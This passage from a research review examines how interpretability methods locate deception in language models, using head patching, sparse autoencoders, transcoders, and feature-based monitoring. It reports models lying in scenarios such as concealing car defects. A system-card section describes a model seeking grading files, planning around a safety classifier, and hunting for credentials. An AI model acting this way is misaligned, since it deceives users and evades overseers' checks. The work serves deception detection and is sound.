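| Investment advice | Commission | Recommending the product that pays the most commission but is worst for the investor |
| Car sales | Selling a defective car | Concealing or playing down a known defect |
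| Job negotiation | A better offer | Claiming a stronger competing offer than the real one |

The rules and private information determine the labels, so the researchers did not need to judge whether each reply was deceptive. However, the labels record only actions, so a maze guide that misreads the map and recommends a longer route counts as deceptive even if it did not intend to deceive.

The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. For each scenario, they kept one honest and one deceptive run. People read the written reasoning and predicted whether the model would deceive. By majority vote, they predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the text stopped just before the sentence that committed the model to deception, and in 78.7% when it included that sentence.

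Vocabulary barely helped predict these sentences in a new environment. Word-based classifiers trained on four environments had an AUROC of at most 0.544 on the fifth, while classifiers using the model's attention patterns reached 0.641 to 0.729. The most useful patterns described whether the model was attending to the current sentence or to earlier text, and how that changed between sentences.

After ranking the heads, Merrill and Srivastava used exact patching on examples from Bluff to find the smallest set of top-ranked heads that at least halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token.

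| Model | Selected heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 8.3% |

All four sizes are powers of two, so the search probably doubled the set each time, and somewhat smaller sets might have been enough.

On new examples from Bluff, patching these heads reduced the deceptive sentence's probability per token by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. In the other four environments, patching them reduced it by 30.7% to 77.3%. This transfer is the strongest part of the result, since bluffing about cards and hiding a car's defects share little vocabulary.

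Four controls used the same number of heads. Patching random heads, or random heads from the same layers, typically reduced the probability by less than 15%, though the reduction reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. In every model, inserting the selected heads' outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences worked less well than inserting their outputs from honest sentences, so replacing the outputs with arbitrary values doesn't explain the full effect.

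The fourth control added an average deceptive-minus-honest direction to the selected heads. It had a weak effect in most models, but in GPT-OSS-20B it reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 50.6% outside Bluff, compared with 77.3% for the honest outputs. Pushing the heads towards deception should not make a deceptive sentence less likely, so much of the effect in that model may come from disturbing the heads.

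The experiment provides less evidence about why the model begins a deceptive sentence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes the model's state, which the preceding text determines, from the random sampling that picks the next token. The honest and deceptive sentences follow the same text, so the model's activations are identical until the first word that differs, and sampling determines which sentence the model produces. The selected heads help the model continue a deceptive sentence, but they may have no part in making it likely to start one.

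Merrill and Srivastava steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the honest direction from ten high-deception starting points in each environment, for the first 50 tokens only. The average rate of deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, and the rate fell in every environment. Halving the probability of each token makes a given 15-token sentence about 33,000 times less likely, but the effect was much smaller in this steering test, which also counts reworded lies.

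This effect is modest, given how much less likely the original sentence became when these heads were patched. Steering for longer might have a larger effect, since the model could return to deception after the first 50 tokens. But the test covered one model and only 50 starting points, so it is weak evidence that these heads control deception in general.

### Units other than heads

One head can carry several kinds of information, and the same information can be spread across several heads. Even a perfect ranking of heads may therefore mix deception with other information. Several methods use units that are smaller than heads or shaped differently.

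A sparse autoencoder, the tool Long and colleagues used to compare truthful and deceptive instructions, treats a feature as the unit. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), it approximates an activation $h$ as

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f z_f\,d_f$$

where $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $z_f$ is how active that feature is. Each feature therefore has a direction, which a researcher can also use for steering, and a condition for when it becomes active.

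Researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most, since tools of this kind "don't speak for themselves" (Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The blog post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* studied a model that Anthropic had trained to deceive, and found 43 features whose activity differed significantly between replies that concealed something and replies that confessed. The difference disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations instead of only the model's replies. Some of the features also reflected language patterns present before the deceptive training, so they were not specific to the deception it introduced.

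A transcoder uses a similar dictionary of features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, rather than to rebuild an activation. Each feature responds to one pattern and writes another, so it describes a step in the computation. In the toy model, a sparse autoencoder at layer 12 could have a feature for the lying signal $u$, which would show that the signal is present. A transcoder at layer 20 could have a feature that responds to $u$ and writes towards "Sydney", which would describe how the model turns the signal into a lie.

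An attribution graph connects such features at particular token positions, with edges that estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Its accuracy depends on how closely the transcoders imitate the MLP blocks. The graph usually takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about "lie" reached a later token, but not why a head attended to that word.

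Distributed alignment search starts from a hypothesis about what the model computes. The researcher names a variable, such as whether the prompt asks for a lie, and the method searches for a subspace of the activations that carries it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. For an activation $b$ from one run and $s$ from another, the patched activation is

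$$b' = b + AA^\top(s - b)$$

The columns of $A$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Patching replaces only the part of the activation in the subspace they span, using values from the second run. Training adjusts $A$ until patching changes the model's answers as the hypothesis predicts. The unit is the subspace that carries the chosen variable.

Suppose the model is lying about a true statement, so it would normally answer "False". The table shows what it should answer when part of its activation is copied from an honest run, depending on what that part carries.

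| Honest run | Instruction | Truth of the statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement, answers "True" | "True" | "False" | "True" |
| False statement, answers "False" | "True" | "True" | "False" |

Only a subspace that carries the instruction should produce "True" in both cases. With only the first honest run, a researcher couldn't tell whether a subspace carries the instruction or the answer.

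The method can also locate the meaning of a task. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that treat invented drugs such as "dimicillin" as real antibiotics because of their endings. Activation patching located the information from the ending at the last token of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Distributed alignment search found directions in the early and middle layers that could strengthen or weaken the behaviour. This behaviour involved no deception, so a well-localized subspace is not evidence of deception unless the hypothesis rules out non-deceptive explanations like this one.

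### Secret-keeping features in Qwen3-4B

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used transcoders and attribution graphs to look for deception in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model. Each of their 100 prompts gave the model a secret string and indicated that the string should stay hidden. A user then asked for it. The researchers classified a reply as non-deceptive if it revealed the string and as deceptive otherwise.

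They selected features by hand, starting from words such as "private" and "hidden" in the attribution graph and following the edges towards the output. They noted features whose labels concerned secrecy, concealment or negation, and kept a feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed the secret.

This gave a list of 112 features, at most 108 of them distinct because some appear more than once under different labels. Most are in layers 0 to 12, and many are labeled "secret". Of the ten that appeared in the most prompts, eight were in layers 23 to 31 and two were in layers 7 and 8.

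Lim and colleagues steered these ten features by adding or subtracting five times their original activity.

| Original reply | Features amplified | Features reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the secret | 50% revealed it | 100% revealed it |
| Revealed the secret | 21% kept it | None kept it |

Reversing the features had a clear effect, and damage to the model probably doesn't explain it, because the model had to reproduce a random string such as "xhf2l1jk" to reveal the secret. But subtracting five times a feature's activity leaves it at −4 times its original value, whereas features are normally zero or positive. The intervention therefore doesn't show what the model would do if the features were absent.

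Amplifying the features had a weaker and less consistent effect. It made the model reveal half of the secrets it originally kept, which should not happen if the features' activity simply increased secrecy. The 21% of secrets that the model newly kept are also ambiguous, because a refusal or an incoherent reply would count as keeping the secret.

The attribution graph was more useful for narrowing the set. Two features, labeled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each fed into six of the ten. Reversing only these two made the model reveal every secret it had kept, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs of the other eight features. Amplifying them made it keep 17.3% of the secrets it had revealed, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs.

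All the control features came from the hand-selected list, so the comparison shows that some secrecy features have more influence than others, but not how they compare with arbitrary features. If the p-values come from ranking the pair against the 28 control pairs, the smallest possible value is about 0.03, so the comparison cannot support the reported $p < 0.001$.

The features were selected by hand, which makes their labels hard to interpret as evidence. The search started from words about secrecy and kept features with labels about secrecy, so it was bound to find a network of secrecy features. Features without an obvious label could have mattered more. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their choices may be biased and that testing features by steering does not remove the problem.

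The definition of deception is a larger limitation. A model that answers "I can't share that" is following an instruction to keep a secret, but it isn't saying anything false. The features may represent the instruction to withhold a string, or just the meaning of "hidden". Testing the features on lies about the capital of Australia, using prompts that don't mention secrecy, would help distinguish these possibilities.

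### Features in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks, and some of these cards now include feature-level work. Anthropic used attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes more extensive monitoring during training.

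Anthropic identified features in that model for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which one of these features was unusually active. An automated system removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deception, and people reviewed the most concerning of the rest. In one episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded.

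An active feature does not prove that the model intends to deceive. In another case, the model planned a way around a safety classifier that had blocked it from writing a dangerous setting into a script. Features related to secrecy and evasion were active, although the text did not mention concealment. But Anthropic had also trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, and its descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. These descriptions can contain invented details, so they don't prove what the model intended either.

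In an episode where the model searched for login credentials, moderately amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" unexpectedly reduced the behaviour, because the model more often recognized the danger and refused. Steering in the opposite direction also reduced it, but the model did the task by ordinary means instead. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong. A deception feature could similarly make a model either more deceptive or more cautious, depending on the context and the steering strength. This may help explain the unexpected result in Qwen3-4B.

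Anthropic also compared the pretrained model with the final one and found that deception and concealment had become modestly less common. It struggled to attribute changes in misaligned behaviour to particular internal representations, partly because the causal effects of individual features often changed during training. A feature that affects deception in one version of a model may therefore need to be tested again in the next.

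### Which methods find known structure

Researchers have no known correct localization of deception to check their results against, so they compare methods on simpler tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with four main tasks: completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, school science questions, and multiple-choice questions about colours. It also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit.

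For each method, they kept only the highest-ranked edges or components and replaced everything else with activations from a different prompt. They measured how much of the model's normal preference for the correct answer survived:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in score between two answers, and $f = 1$ means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. The last three columns of the table show how far $f$ was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. The column for the known circuit shows the AUROC for identifying its edges, so higher is better.

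| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Edges, integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Edges, integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
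| Exact patching, edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not tested |

Integrating over inputs gave the best results overall, but plain attribution patching did slightly better on the hard science questions. Edge scores did far better than component scores, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges, which makes component circuits look large. Still, the experiments on lying mostly rank whole heads, so they may miss detail that edge scores would show.

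Exact patching of edges did surprisingly badly on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it takes so long. It also tests each edge alone, and those results may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Measuring every edge exactly is therefore not necessarily the best guide to a whole circuit.

The benchmark also tests whether methods can find a variable inside an activation. For multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, one such variable is the position of the correct option. Interventions on the subspace found by distributed alignment search had the predicted effect in 77% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 66% when choosing among the activation's ordinary dimensions and 58% when choosing among sparse autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it uses the hypothesis to learn its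 directions, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without it. The ranking may also differ for other uses. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines for steering.

Entrants in a competition based on the benchmark improved some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did removing edges whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. No method was best on every task and metric.

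Adding nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search also raised its scores. In Llama, the average score for the variable that represents a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method can find variables that the model doesn't have. Similarly, control tasks show that a flexible probe can learn random labels.

A plausible hypothesis can fail even on a simple task. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that represents carrying the one in two-digit addition. Distributed alignment search scored 54% in Llama and 31% in Gemma, where every method was near chance. The models may add numbers without such a variable, or they may represent it in a way that the methods can't detect.

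Deception is harder to locate in several respects than the variables in the benchmark's tasks. Those tasks have short answers and fixed pairs of prompts, and each hypothesis specifies what should happen after an intervention. Researchers don't agree on an equivalent variable for deception, so a search based on secret-keeping in Qwen3-4B and one based on longer routes through a maze could both succeed while finding different things.

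A circuit for lying must also include the parts that process the question and produce an answer, so a high score for $f$ wouldn't show that its components are specific to deception. A false answer also doesn't reveal the process that produced it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* warns against treating a later false report as evidence that the model had already committed to deceiving. It also warns against treating behaviour that functions as deception as if it were a strategy the model developed independently. A method could identify exactly which components produce a false answer without showing whether they carry out an earlier commitment to deceive or a strategy the model developed independently.

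## Telling deception components from task components

Suppose that zeroing one head makes Llama-3.1-8B answer "Canberra" after a prompt to lie about Australia's capital. The head may be specific to deception, or it may do something that honest tasks also require. To lie on request, the model has to follow an instruction, recall the true answer, turn it into a different one and choose a word for it, and it does all of these things in honest tasks too. If the head helps the model follow any unusual instruction, or convert any answer into its opposite, zeroing it could restore the honest answer just as well.

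The question format affects which components researchers are likely to misidentify. With one-word answers, a head that recalls capitals would probably not look like a deception head, because a lying model that can no longer recall "Canberra" will still give wrong answers. With true-or-false questions it could, because the model would have to guess, and its rate of false answers would fall from nearly 100% to about 50%.

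### Heads that carry a task

Language models can infer a task from examples. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a model will usually continue with "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the task from the examples to the point where the model answers. For each task, they:

1. averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with correct examples;
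2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the task was no longer clear;
3. inserted one head's average output into a shuffled run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

In GPT-J, they kept the 10 of 448 heads with the largest average effect across tasks, most of them in the early-middle layers. The sum of these heads' average outputs for task $t$ is its function vector:

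$$v_t = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{l,h}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{l,h}$ is the average output of head $h$ in layer $l$. Adding the vector at the last token, about a third of the way up the network, makes a model perform the task without any examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama-2-70B. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so it seems to trigger later processing instead of writing the answer directly.

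A task component could easily be mistaken for a lying component. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to prompts of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the share of completions that gave the antonym rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. These completions are false, but the vector came from an antonym task that involves no deception.

Depth doesn't separate deception components from task components either. Todd and colleagues added the vector at layer 26 of 80 in Llama-2-70B, just above layers 19 to 23, where Campbell and colleagues found their lying heads in the chat version of the same model. Token position doesn't separate them any better. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors form mainly at the colon just before an answer. The template tokens that Huan and colleagues studied also come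 just before the answer, so a model might prepare many kinds of answer there, not only lies.

A direct check would test whether the lying heads are also function-vector heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages each head's score over 37 tasks, which favours heads that serve many tasks. Neither Huan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared their lying heads with such a ranking.

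Even a complete list of function-vector heads would not cover all task-semantic information. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used seven relations, such as antonyms and translation, to score heads by the effect of patching them and by whether their outputs were similar for prompts about the same relation, regardless of language or question format. The heads that scored highest on each measure lay in similar layers but were almost entirely different. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two top-20 lists had one head in common.

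Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one case, the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted an opening bracket. Patching selects heads by their effect on the answer in one format, so heads found using "True" and "False" answers may partly carry information about that format.

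### Stages of processing by depth

A common picture is that a model works out the meaning of a prompt first and deceives later. Research on what layers do at different depths gives it some support. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed four stages:

- **Detokenization:** the first layers combine pieces of words and names into units.
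- **Feature engineering:** the early and middle layers build up information about meaning, with little progress towards the next token.
- **Prediction ensembling:** from about halfway, many components push towards plausible next tokens.
- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers remove information that would blur the prediction.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the first stage, tracing the assembly of words to the first 6% to 30% of layers in twelve models. *Layer by Layer* (2025) provides evidence about the middle layers. It used each layer's activations as summaries of text and tested them on a range of tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

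In text models, it is normal for a deception probe to peak halfway through the network. This may not hold for every kind of model. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) tested models that process video and other media and found that no single depth was best for all of them. Qwen3-VL did best at its final layer.

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can happen at once. Huan and colleagues propose a sharper division for lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which processing is mostly truth-oriented up to layer 10, layers 10 to 15 work on the request to lie, and later layers refine the lie. They base this partly on how strongly each layer's activations point along a lying direction, which shows in which layers the signal appears but not how those layers use it.

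### Negation at the same depth as lying

If the middle layers were used only for deception, honest tasks would not depend on them in the same way. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a test in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with and without "not".

By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it. The researchers restricted the last token's attention to itself and the first token in a window of layers. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the window was around layer 14. The attention outputs there promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". MLP blocks in roughly layers 17 to 25 then promoted the final answer.

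| Process in Llama-3.1-8B | Layers | Does the task involve lying? |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" becomes readable at the phrase it negates | By 4 | No |
| The truth direction starts to rotate | About 9 | Yes |
| Blocking attention to "Australia" or "lie" has most effect | 10 to 12 | Yes |
| The strongest lying heads | 13 to 15 | Yes |
| Attention that negation depends on | About 14 | No |
| MLP blocks that promote the negated answer | About 17 to 25 | No |

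The overlap at layers 13 to 15 makes sense if lying uses the same mechanism as negation. Asking a model to lie about Australia's capital is in effect asking for an Australian city that is not the capital. But Zhou and colleagues tested the attention in whole layers, so we don't know whether negation and lying use the same heads. The comparison is also limited because the lying experiments used the instruction-tuned version of the model.

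After about layer 9, the model processes the task and the lie in the same layers, so a component's depth alone can't show which it serves. A head in layer 14, for example, could serve lying, negation or both. Meaning comes before deception only in the weak sense that a model must represent "Australia" and "lie" before it can combine them.

Removing some components also makes a model's answers to negated prompts more accurate, although no lie is involved. Llama preferred the correct answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, and the models made errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Disabling attention from a middle-to-late layer upwards raised Llama's accuracy to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads that promote words commonly associated with the prompt.

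Wang (2026) found something similar in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, which studied three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four examples. Some of the task-sensitive heads supported the correct answer, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, though the models started only slightly above chance. The roles also changed with the task. In Pythia-410M, one group of cancellers supported the correct answer when the task was to give antonyms.

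The effect of a negation head can differ even between two sets of negated sentences. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found a small set of heads, including head 11 in layer 5, whose removal made the model less sensitive to negation. On a second dataset, removing the same heads made the model more sensitive to negation.

Recognizing a negation and applying it also seem to be separate operations. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, built function vectors for finding the negating word in a sentence and for finding the part of the sentence it affects. On examples the models could solve with demonstrations, the vectors for finding the negating word restored 80% to 90% of correct answers without demonstrations, while those for finding the affected part restored 0% to 50%. Lying may divide similarly, with some heads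 detecting the instruction to lie and others determining which answer it should change.

Pandey provides direct evidence that lying shares heads with honest tasks. Pandey ranked heads in seven models by how strongly they write to the residual stream, and the rankings for instructed lying and sycophancy correlated at 0.73 to 0.93. The overlap among the top heads varied more, with 25 of 34 shared in Qwen3-8B, 10 of 40 in Phi-4 and 7 of 26 in Gemma-2-9B, but all of these are well above chance. Pandey reports that the same heads also matter when the model simply judges whether a statement is true, which involves no deception. Many of the heads found by a search for lying may therefore be involved in evaluating facts.

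### Rotation without deception

The rotation of the truth direction looks more specific to lying than a head's location does, since the direction ends up nearly reversed. Yang and colleagues tested this with their viewpoint task. In this task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other, and the prompt states that a plant is on Alice's left. The model has to say which side the plant is on from either Alice's or Bob's point of view, so it has to reverse the stated answer for Bob.

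The researchers computed a left-right direction for each viewpoint, and the two rotated apart as the truth directions do when the model lies.

Hallucination served as the opposite control, because a hallucinating model gives false answers without being asked to. The researchers compared known statements with ones the model usually judged incorrectly. The table gives the average drop in cosine similarity between early and late layers.

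| Task | Is the answer false? | Must the model convert a known answer? | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | Yes | 1.447 |
| Bob's viewpoint | No | Yes | 1.402 |
| Hallucination | Yes | No | 0.881 |

The drop is large when the model has to convert an answer it already has, whether or not the converted answer is false. The gap between lying and the viewpoint task is 0.045, about a fifth of the standard deviation across the lying prompts. A monitor that flagged large rotations would therefore also flag honest tasks, such as helping someone read a map from the other side of the table.

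The hallucination result is harder to interpret. True and false statements were less clearly separated when the model hallucinated, and their activations formed curves in the later layers. A single direction describes such data poorly, so the smaller drop could mean either less rotation or no stable direction to rotate. Sycophancy doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because it also requires a conversion, but its drop was not significant.

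Rotation could still help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake if the task gives no other reason to convert the answer. But it can't show that a model is lying when the task calls for a reversal.

The viewpoint task could also reveal more about the heads in layers 13 to 15, which Yang and colleagues patched only in the lying task. A researcher could patch the same heads from runs about Bob into runs about Alice. If the model then answered from Bob's point of view, the heads would be converting answers in general. If nothing changed, there would be much stronger evidence that their role is specific to lying.

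### Checks on honest answers and general ability

Huan and colleagues checked whether their interventions affected more than lying. They again zeroed the MLP blocks at the template tokens in windows of five layers, this time while the model answered truthfully. The scores changed little except for a dip around layer 2, where the effect on lying was also largest. They attribute the dip to the automatic judge, which failed to recognize the correct answer when the model phrased it differently. Zeroing the attention outputs at the same tokens also had little effect on truthful answers.

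These checks make it unlikely that the blocks are needed for every answer. They don't show that the blocks are specific to lying, because the truthful prompts contained no unusual instruction. If the blocks handled any instruction that changes the default answer, such as "reply in French", the results would look the same.

The second check used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Huan and colleagues steered layers 10 to 15 along a direction that separates honest from lying prompts. At a strength of 1.0, steering raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% on prompts that asked for lies.

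| Steering strength | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (towards lying) | 57.1% |
| 0 | 61.3% |
| 0.5 (towards honesty) | 59.4% |
| 1.0 (towards honesty) | 59.7% |

Steering towards honesty tripled the rate of honesty and lowered the test score by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The drop is small relative to the gain in honesty, but it is probably not just noise if the score comes from the full test of about 14,000 questions. Steering away from honesty also lowered the score, which suggests that some of the loss comes from disturbing the model rather than from making it more honest.

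Huan and colleagues report benchmark results for steering, but they don't report truthful answers or MMLU scores with the 12 heads removed. This leaves a large gap in the evidence for their most precise localization. They call them lying heads, but removing heads that handle negation or instructions could produce the same result.

### A four-way test

A stricter test would apply the same intervention to four kinds of task. With true-or-false statements, a researcher could ask the model to:

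- lie about whether a statement is true;
- answer honestly;
- answer in an agreed code, where "True" means false and "False" means true;
- solve unrelated problems, such as arithmetic.

The code requires the same facts and reversal as the lie, but it misleads nobody because the user knows how to read the answer. The table uses invented percentages to illustrate what removing different components might do. The lying column gives the share of false answers, and the other columns give the share of correct answers.

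| Component removed | Lying | Honest answers | Coded answers | Unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Specific to deception | 10% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Negation | 10% | 94% | 12% | 78% |
| Fact recall | 50% | 50% | 50% | 79% |

Removing the deception-specific component affects only lying. Removing the negation component makes the model give the unreversed answer in both the lying and the coded task, but does not affect its honest answers. Without the fact-recall component, the model guesses in all three tasks that use the fact.

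A simple summary is the drop in lying minus the largest change in any other column:

$$S = \Delta_{\text{lying}} - \max\left(|\Delta_{\text{honest}}|,\ |\Delta_{\text{coded}}|,\ |\Delta_{\text{unrelated}}|\right)$$

This gives 85 for the deception-specific component, 85 − 78 = 7 for negation and 45 − 45 = 0 for fact recall. If the researcher had tested only lying and honest answers, as Huan and colleagues did with the MLP blocks, the deception-specific and negation components would have been almost impossible to tell apart.

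Some components would still need a further check. A head that helps the model follow any unusual instruction would produce the same pattern as the negation component, but it would also matter for instructions that don't involve negation, such as "reply in French". A head that writes "True" or "False" would look like a fact-recall component. Stating the fact in the prompt would distinguish the two, because the model would no longer need to recall the fact but would still have to write the answer.

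The most important false positive is a head that responds to the word "lie". It would produce the deception-specific pattern because the coded task doesn't contain the word. To rule this out, the lying column should include reworded instructions and scenarios where the model has a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. If removing the head stops only the instructed lies, the head probably responds to the instruction.

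An unchanged score is also weaker evidence when the researcher removes several heads together, because their effects can cancel out. In one of Wang's tasks, removing the supporting heads lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.25, removing the cancelling heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both had no net effect. Similarly, removing a set of lying heads could leave coded answers unchanged even if individual heads in the set affect those answers. Testing smaller groups would reveal these effects.

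A researcher who uses steering should run all four tasks at several strengths. Luikham subtracted a deception direction taken from the replies in spontaneous runs. At a strength of 0.5, the average omission score fell from 49.7 to 37.4 and the replies stayed coherent. At 1.5, the score rose to 75.4 and coherence fell from 100 to 56. A garbled reply may well leave out the information the judge is looking for, so at that strength damage to the model could be mistaken for deception.

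## When other components compensate

In the toy model of a lie, a head in layer 5 adds $3u$ to the residual stream, and an MLP block in layer 20 responds to $u$ by favouring "Sydney". Suppose there is also a backup head in layer 12. In runs with an instruction to lie, the backup head adds any $u$ needed to bring the total to $3u$, so it adds nothing as long as the head in layer 5 works.

| Head removed | Layer 5 adds | Layer 12 adds | Amount of $u$ at layer 20 | Answer |
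|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | Sydney |
| Layer 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Sydney |
| Layer 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Sydney |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Canberra |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one component at a time would report that neither matters.

Activation patching does slightly better. Inserting the layer-5 head's honest output into a lying run has no effect, because the backup compensates, but inserting its lying output into an honest run produces the lie. Neither direction reveals the backup, because its output is zero in both honest runs and ordinary lying runs. For the same reason, attribution patching gives the backup a score of exactly zero.

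### Redundant and opposing components

Two heads can also be redundant without either being a backup, for example when both always write the signal and the MLP block needs only one. Removing one head at a time misses such a pair, but patching from a lying run into an honest one finds both. The heads Pandey studied may be redundant in this way.

Opposing components distort the results differently. Suppose the head in layer 5 adds $5u$ and a head in layer 12 cancels 40% of the $u$ it receives, leaving $3u$. Removing the first head lowers the signal by only $3u$, so ablation understates its contribution. Removing the second head raises the signal to $5u$ and strengthens the lie. A ranking by how much each removal reduces lying would put the second head at the bottom, below heads that do nothing. Campbell and colleagues suspected that some heads in their five layers inhibit the correct answer,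 and a search that keeps only helpful heads will discard any that do.

### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They measured how much each layer's own output raised the score of the model's top answer, then how far the score fell when they replaced that output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the increase. They had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer also disrupts later layers that depend on it.

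When researchers ablated an attention layer in their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks that normally lowered the answer's score also lowered it less. The other attention layers barely changed. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

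Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, and in those cases removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

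Some of this repair happens without any backup component. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this amplification. It also depends on what replaces the head's output. For the tokens that one head in Pythia-160M helped most, normalization amplified the remaining signal on all of them when they zeroed the head, and on 91% when they used its output from unrelated text. Huan and colleagues' lying experiments also zeroed heads, so their measured effects may include some of this rescaling.

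### Repair or release

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is the release of an existing opposition, rather than a component switching on when another fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Several lying experiments use the same format, but here the models answered honestly. One or two neurons per model accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict.

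The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually instead of deleting it. They set the strength $\lambda$ to 1 for the neuron's normal value and −1 for its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value. Within that range, the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict followed an approximately straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

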